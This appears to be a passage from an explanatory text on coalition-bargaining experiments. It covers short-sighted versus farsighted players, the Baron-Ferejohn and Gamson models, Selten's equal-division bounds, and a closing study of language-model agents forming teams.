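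A player 35 who proposes the grand coalition, as Jandoc and Juarez's equilibrium strategy prescribes, therefore earns less than one who invites player 20. The equilibrium strategy is the best one only against people who also play it. As players 20 learned to refuse, the average value of inviting them fell from $3.11 in the early games to $2.61 in the later ones, but the invitation remained player 35's best proposal.

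The 73% of proposals in which player 35 invited player 20 are therefore weak evidence about foresight. Player 35 would make this proposal whether they wanted the largest immediate share or had worked out how to end up alone. These two types of player would vote differently afterwards on whether to stay together.

Short-sighted players also harm players who reason further ahead. Refusing to form a pair is safe for player 20 only if player 35 would refuse to join 45, and in the experiment about a third of those in the role of player 35 accepted 45's invitation. When player 20 refused an opening invitation from 35, player 20 finished with nothing in about a quarter of the games.

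A few short-sighted people can affect many groups. If 23% of people are short-sighted, the chance that a group of three contains at least one is 1 − 0.77³, or 54%. The damage depends on the short-sighted player's power, since player 45 is never the weaker member of a pair. The chance that at least one of players 20 and 35 is short-sighted is 1 − 0.77², or 41%.

### Sorting the students into types

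The 23% is Jandoc and Juarez's own estimate. They compared each student's choices with three models.

- Equilibrium: propose and accept the grand coalition, and accept a pair only as its stronger member.
- Short-sighted: propose or accept a pair as its weaker member.
- Best response to the other students: invite a weaker player, exclude that player afterwards, and refuse pairs with a stronger player. With power 20, this is the same as the equilibrium.

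For each student and model, they calculated a score,

Σₜ (cₜ − pₜ)² / T.

Here pₜ is 1 if the student had a chance to follow the model in round t and 0 otherwise, cₜ is 1 if the student did so and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of rounds. Each missed chance adds 1 to the sum, so a lower score means a better fit. They assigned each student to the model with the lowest score.

| | Equilibrium | Short-sighted | Best response |
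|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Early games | 41% | 29% | 30% |
| Later games | 55% | 19% | 26% |

The fall in short-sighted play is consistent with the rise in grand coalitions, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The equilibrium and the best response differ mainly in what a student proposes with power 35 or 45. In 12 paid games, a student could expect to make the first proposal with one of these powers fewer than three times. The short-sighted model applies only to the weaker member of a possible pair, so rounds played with power 45 can't test it.

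The method also places every student in one of the three types, even if all three fit badly. Gill and Rosokha, by contrast, left about a third of their students unclassified. The formula as printed cannot produce a score above 1, but the paper reports scores as high as 11.6, so the actual calculation must have been different.

The mix of types also varied greatly between sessions. In one session of nine students, seven counted as short-sighted and none as equilibrium players. In a session of 15, one counted as short-sighted and ten as equilibrium players. Students in the same session learned from playing one another, so the 132 students are not independent observations. Far more than 23% of students in the role of player 20 accepted a pair when invited, so some students not classed as short-sighted sometimes made short-sighted choices.

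### The uncertain effect of higher stakes

In the last game, Jandoc and Juarez raised the prize to $50 in five sessions and to $20 in three, and left it at $5 in the other three. Quantal response equilibrium predicts fewer errors at higher stakes, but the full-foresight and level-k predictions stay the same.

Grand coalitions formed in 62% of the $50 games and 40% of the others. When Jandoc and Juarez compared whole sessions, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). In a regression on individual games, the $50 prize did have a significant effect. But only 18 groups played for $50, and the $20 games produced fewer grand coalitions than the $5 games. A large prize may make people more careful, but this experiment cannot establish this.

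### Majority votes on how to split the money

In the 20-35-45 game, a fixed rule divides the prize, so the players bargain only over who belongs to the coalition. Other experiments let people bargain over the shares as well. The standard model is that of Baron and Ferejohn (1989). A randomly drawn player proposes a division, and the group votes on it. If the majority rejects it, the computer draws another proposer, and so on until a proposal passes.

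With three players who are equally likely to propose, each can expect a third of the money before the draw. A rejection leads to a new draw, so a voter with foresight accepts a third and rejects anything less. The proposer needs only one other vote, and so offers one player a third, gives the other nothing, and keeps two thirds. If a payoff in the next round is worth only δ times as much as one now, the proposer keeps 1 − δ/3. A voter with a horizon of one would accept any positive offer, because a rejection pays nothing immediately.

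The sociologist William Gamson proposed a different rule in 1961. Partners in a coalition share its gains in proportion to the votes they bring, and whoever forms the coalition chooses the partner with the fewest votes. The fixed division in the 20-35-45 game follows the first part of this rule. Support for it comes mostly from the data on cabinet posts that Acemoglu and colleagues cite.

In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) tested the two theories against each other. Groups of three students at Ohio State University divided $30. In some sessions each student had 33 votes, and in others two students had 45 votes and the third had 9. In both cases any two students had a majority, so a student with 9 votes had as much bargaining power as one with 45. But under Gamson's rule, a student with 45 votes who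 joins one with 9 should get 45/54 of the money, or 83%.

In one version with unequal votes, all three were equally likely to propose. In another, the chance was proportional to the votes, so the player with 9 votes proposed only one time in 11. In the Baron-Ferejohn equilibrium, that player must still expect a third of the money, and can do so only by receiving many invitations. If q is the probability that a player with 45 votes invites the one with 9,

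(1/11)(2/3) + (10/11)(q)(1/3) = 1/3, so q = 9/10.

The table gives the results for students who had taken part before. Its first two rows cover proposals that gave money to only two players.

| | Baron-Ferejohn | Gamson's rule | Experienced students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share, equal votes | 67% | 50% | 55% |
| Share of a proposer with 45 votes | 67% | 83% | 57% |
| Proposers with 45 votes who offer money to the player with 9, equal chances of proposing | 50% | 100% | 61% |
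| The same, chances proportional to votes | 90% | 100% | 77% |

Changing how many votes each player had hardly affected how the money was split, which counts heavily against Gamson's rule. The choice of partner also moved in the direction the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts, but proposers took much less than the predicted two thirds.

Voters' behavior explains much of this restraint. Both new and experienced students rejected nearly all offers below a third. They accepted offers of exactly a third only about half the time, and often rejected offers between $10 and $14. Their votes depended almost entirely on their own share, and hardly on what the proposer kept or whether the third player got nothing.

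Fréchette and colleagues calculated that proposers maximized their expected payoff by offering between 45% and 50%, close to what proposers actually offered. Their calculation seems to count a rejected proposal as worth nothing, although the proposer could still expect about $10 from the next round. Including that $10 in their estimates for new players with equal votes lowers the best offer from 48% to about 42%. This is still well above a third, so generous offers make sense even for a selfish proposer.

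When a delay halved the money, the proposer's equilibrium share rose from 67% to 83%, but the share that experienced students demanded as proposers in the last three elections rose only from 55% to 61%. Voters accepted lower offers as soon as delay became costly, but proposers took time to notice.

### A different bargaining procedure

Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004), in *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, added an experiment on demand bargaining, a procedure Morelli had modelled in 1999. Players take turns saying how much they want. As soon as the demands of a majority fit within the money available, that majority can close the deal.

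In the equilibrium, the first two players each take half, whatever their votes. If the first player asks for more than half, the second can ask for slightly less than the first, and the third will then prefer to join the second. The first player has to look two moves ahead to see this. Students who did not look that far ahead did worse. In the sessions with equal votes, new players who ended up outside the coalition after a third demand had asked for 58% on average, compared with 49% for those inside it.

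Fréchette and colleagues also tested Gamson's rule under the conditions most favourable to it. Two students had two votes each and the third had one. In one version, each student kept all the money they won. In the other, students with two votes kept only half of theirs, as if sharing it with another party member, so fairness favoured giving them a larger share.

| Average share in two-player coalitions | One vote | Two votes |
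|---|---|---|
| Gamson's rule, for a coalition of one and two votes | 33% | 67% |
| Keep everything, experienced | 49% | 50% |
| Take home half, new players | 42% | 54% |
| Take home half, experienced | 46% | 52% |

Players with one vote received less when fairness considerations favored the other players, but they learned to use their bargaining power. In the last five rounds with experienced students, none of the one-vote players' shares was closer to Gamson's rule than to an even split.

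These results do not explain why parties' cabinet shares rise with their vote shares. In their 2003 paper, the same researchers simulated 198 elections in which every player followed the Baron-Ferejohn equilibrium. They then regressed each party's share of the gains on its share of the votes, as political scientists do with cabinets. The simulated data showed a clear link, with a coefficient of 0.40. In the students' data, the coefficient was 0.37 for new players and 0.28 for experienced ones. The link appears because larger parties propose more often and proposers keep more, even though nobody follows Gamson's rule. Cabinet shares that rise with votes are therefore weak evidence about how parties bargain.

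### Errors and mistaken beliefs about whose turn is next

A quantal response equilibrium, in which people make errors and expect others to make them, can account for several of these results at once. Nunnari and Zapal (2016), in *Gambler's fallacy and imperfect best response in legislative bargaining*, fitted one to laboratory data from the Baron-Ferejohn game and found that it explained behaviour better than a model without errors. In the fitted model, a higher offer makes a yes vote more likely but never certain. Proposers mostly pay only as many partners as they need, and give them more than the equilibrium without errors requires.

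In the three-player game, a voter who is offered exactly a third is indifferent between accepting and waiting, so the logit formula predicts acceptance half of the time, which is about what Fréchette and colleagues observed. A proposer who expects this has a reason to offer more than a third to make acceptance more likely.

Nunnari and Zapal improved the fit further by adding the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random event becomes less likely after it has just happened. Someone who believes this will think that the present proposer is unlikely to be drawn again. In the extreme case, a voter is sure that one of the other two players will propose next. If the next proposal follows the equilibrium without errors, the voter expects

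(1/2)(2/3) + (1/2)(1/2)(1/3) = 5/12,

or 42% of the money, and so demands more than a third. This mistake concerns the rules of chance, and a person can make it while looking many rounds ahead.

A preference for equal shares could also lead players to reject offers above a third, so a good fit to these data alone does not show that errors cause the rejections. Changes with experience provide one clue, since errors and mistaken beliefs should fade with practice more readily than a sense of fairness.

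### Theories that start from equal shares

People are also drawn to equal division when the same group bargains repeatedly. In a 2012 experiment by John Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten, three players could form a coalition by accepting one of themselves as an agent, who then divided the coalition's earnings. Some pairs earned more than others, so the players differed in strength. An agent could keep more in one round, but the others might then choose a different agent in the next.

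In single rounds, strong players often took more than the others, but over the whole series payoffs were close to equal, and equal division was the best predictor for about 80% of groups. Players tended to vote out selfish agents. An agent who planned for only one round would have ignored the risk of being voted out, but so would a farsighted person who expected others to forgive. Jandoc and Juarez note that the experiment does not address the conflict between short-sighted and farsighted payoffs, which their own experiment is designed to address.

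Selten had already built a theory around equal shares in the 1980s. He based it on how people bargained in three-player experiments, rather than starting with ideally rational players and weakening them. He concluded that people use simple calculations to decide the least they will accept, and these minimum payoffs are his equal-division bounds. A player may consider an equal share of what all three can earn, or half of what a strong pair can earn. The theory predicts that the division will give each player at least their bound.

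A simplified version shows how this differs from the core. Suppose Ann and Bo earn 90 as a duo, either of them earns 30 with Cy, and the trio earns 120. Half of 90 is more than a third of 120, so Ann and Bo each insist on at least 45, which leaves Cy with at most 30. The core also limits Cy to 30, but it allows a split that few people would expect Ann to accept, in which Bo takes 90 and she gets nothing. That split is in the core because no coalition could do better by leaving.

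The same reasoning does fairly well in the majority experiments. Any two players can take the $30, so an equal split gives each of them $15. In two-player coalitions with equal votes, proposers received about $16.50 and their partners about $13.50.

Selten also argued that a theory should lose credit for vague predictions. His measure of success is the proportion of observed outcomes that a theory predicts, minus the proportion of all possible outcomes that it allows. A theory that allows every outcome is always right but scores zero. If a theory allows 20% of possible divisions and 70% of groups choose one of them, it scores 0.5. By this measure, the myopic stable set does badly when three people divide a prize by majority vote, because it allows any two of them to split the prize in any way.

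Selten derived the bounds from what people had done, so they need testing on games he did not use to design them. They also don't cover what happens after a coalition forms. They could help to predict what player 20 would demand from player 35 if the two could bargain over shares, but not whether player 35 would keep the bargain.

### Coalitions of language models

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with AI systems instead of people. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents based on language models from 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3) sort themselves into teams to answer questions. A team's value rose with the range of its members' skills and fell with its size, and members shared it equally. One agent could move at a time, until none wanted to move or 30 rounds had passed. The final teams were Nash stable in 41.8% of 400 runs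 when the prompt simply asked for a preference, in 58.4% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 73.2% when it led the agent through skills, team costs and value per member. A rule of always joining the team with the highest immediate value per member reached 52.1%. Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking each agent three times whether it preferred another team and taking the majority answer. An agent that consistently misjudged its payoffs could therefore count towards stability, while one that kept changing its answer would not. Nash stability also considers only a single move, so a high score is not evidence that the agents thought further ahead.
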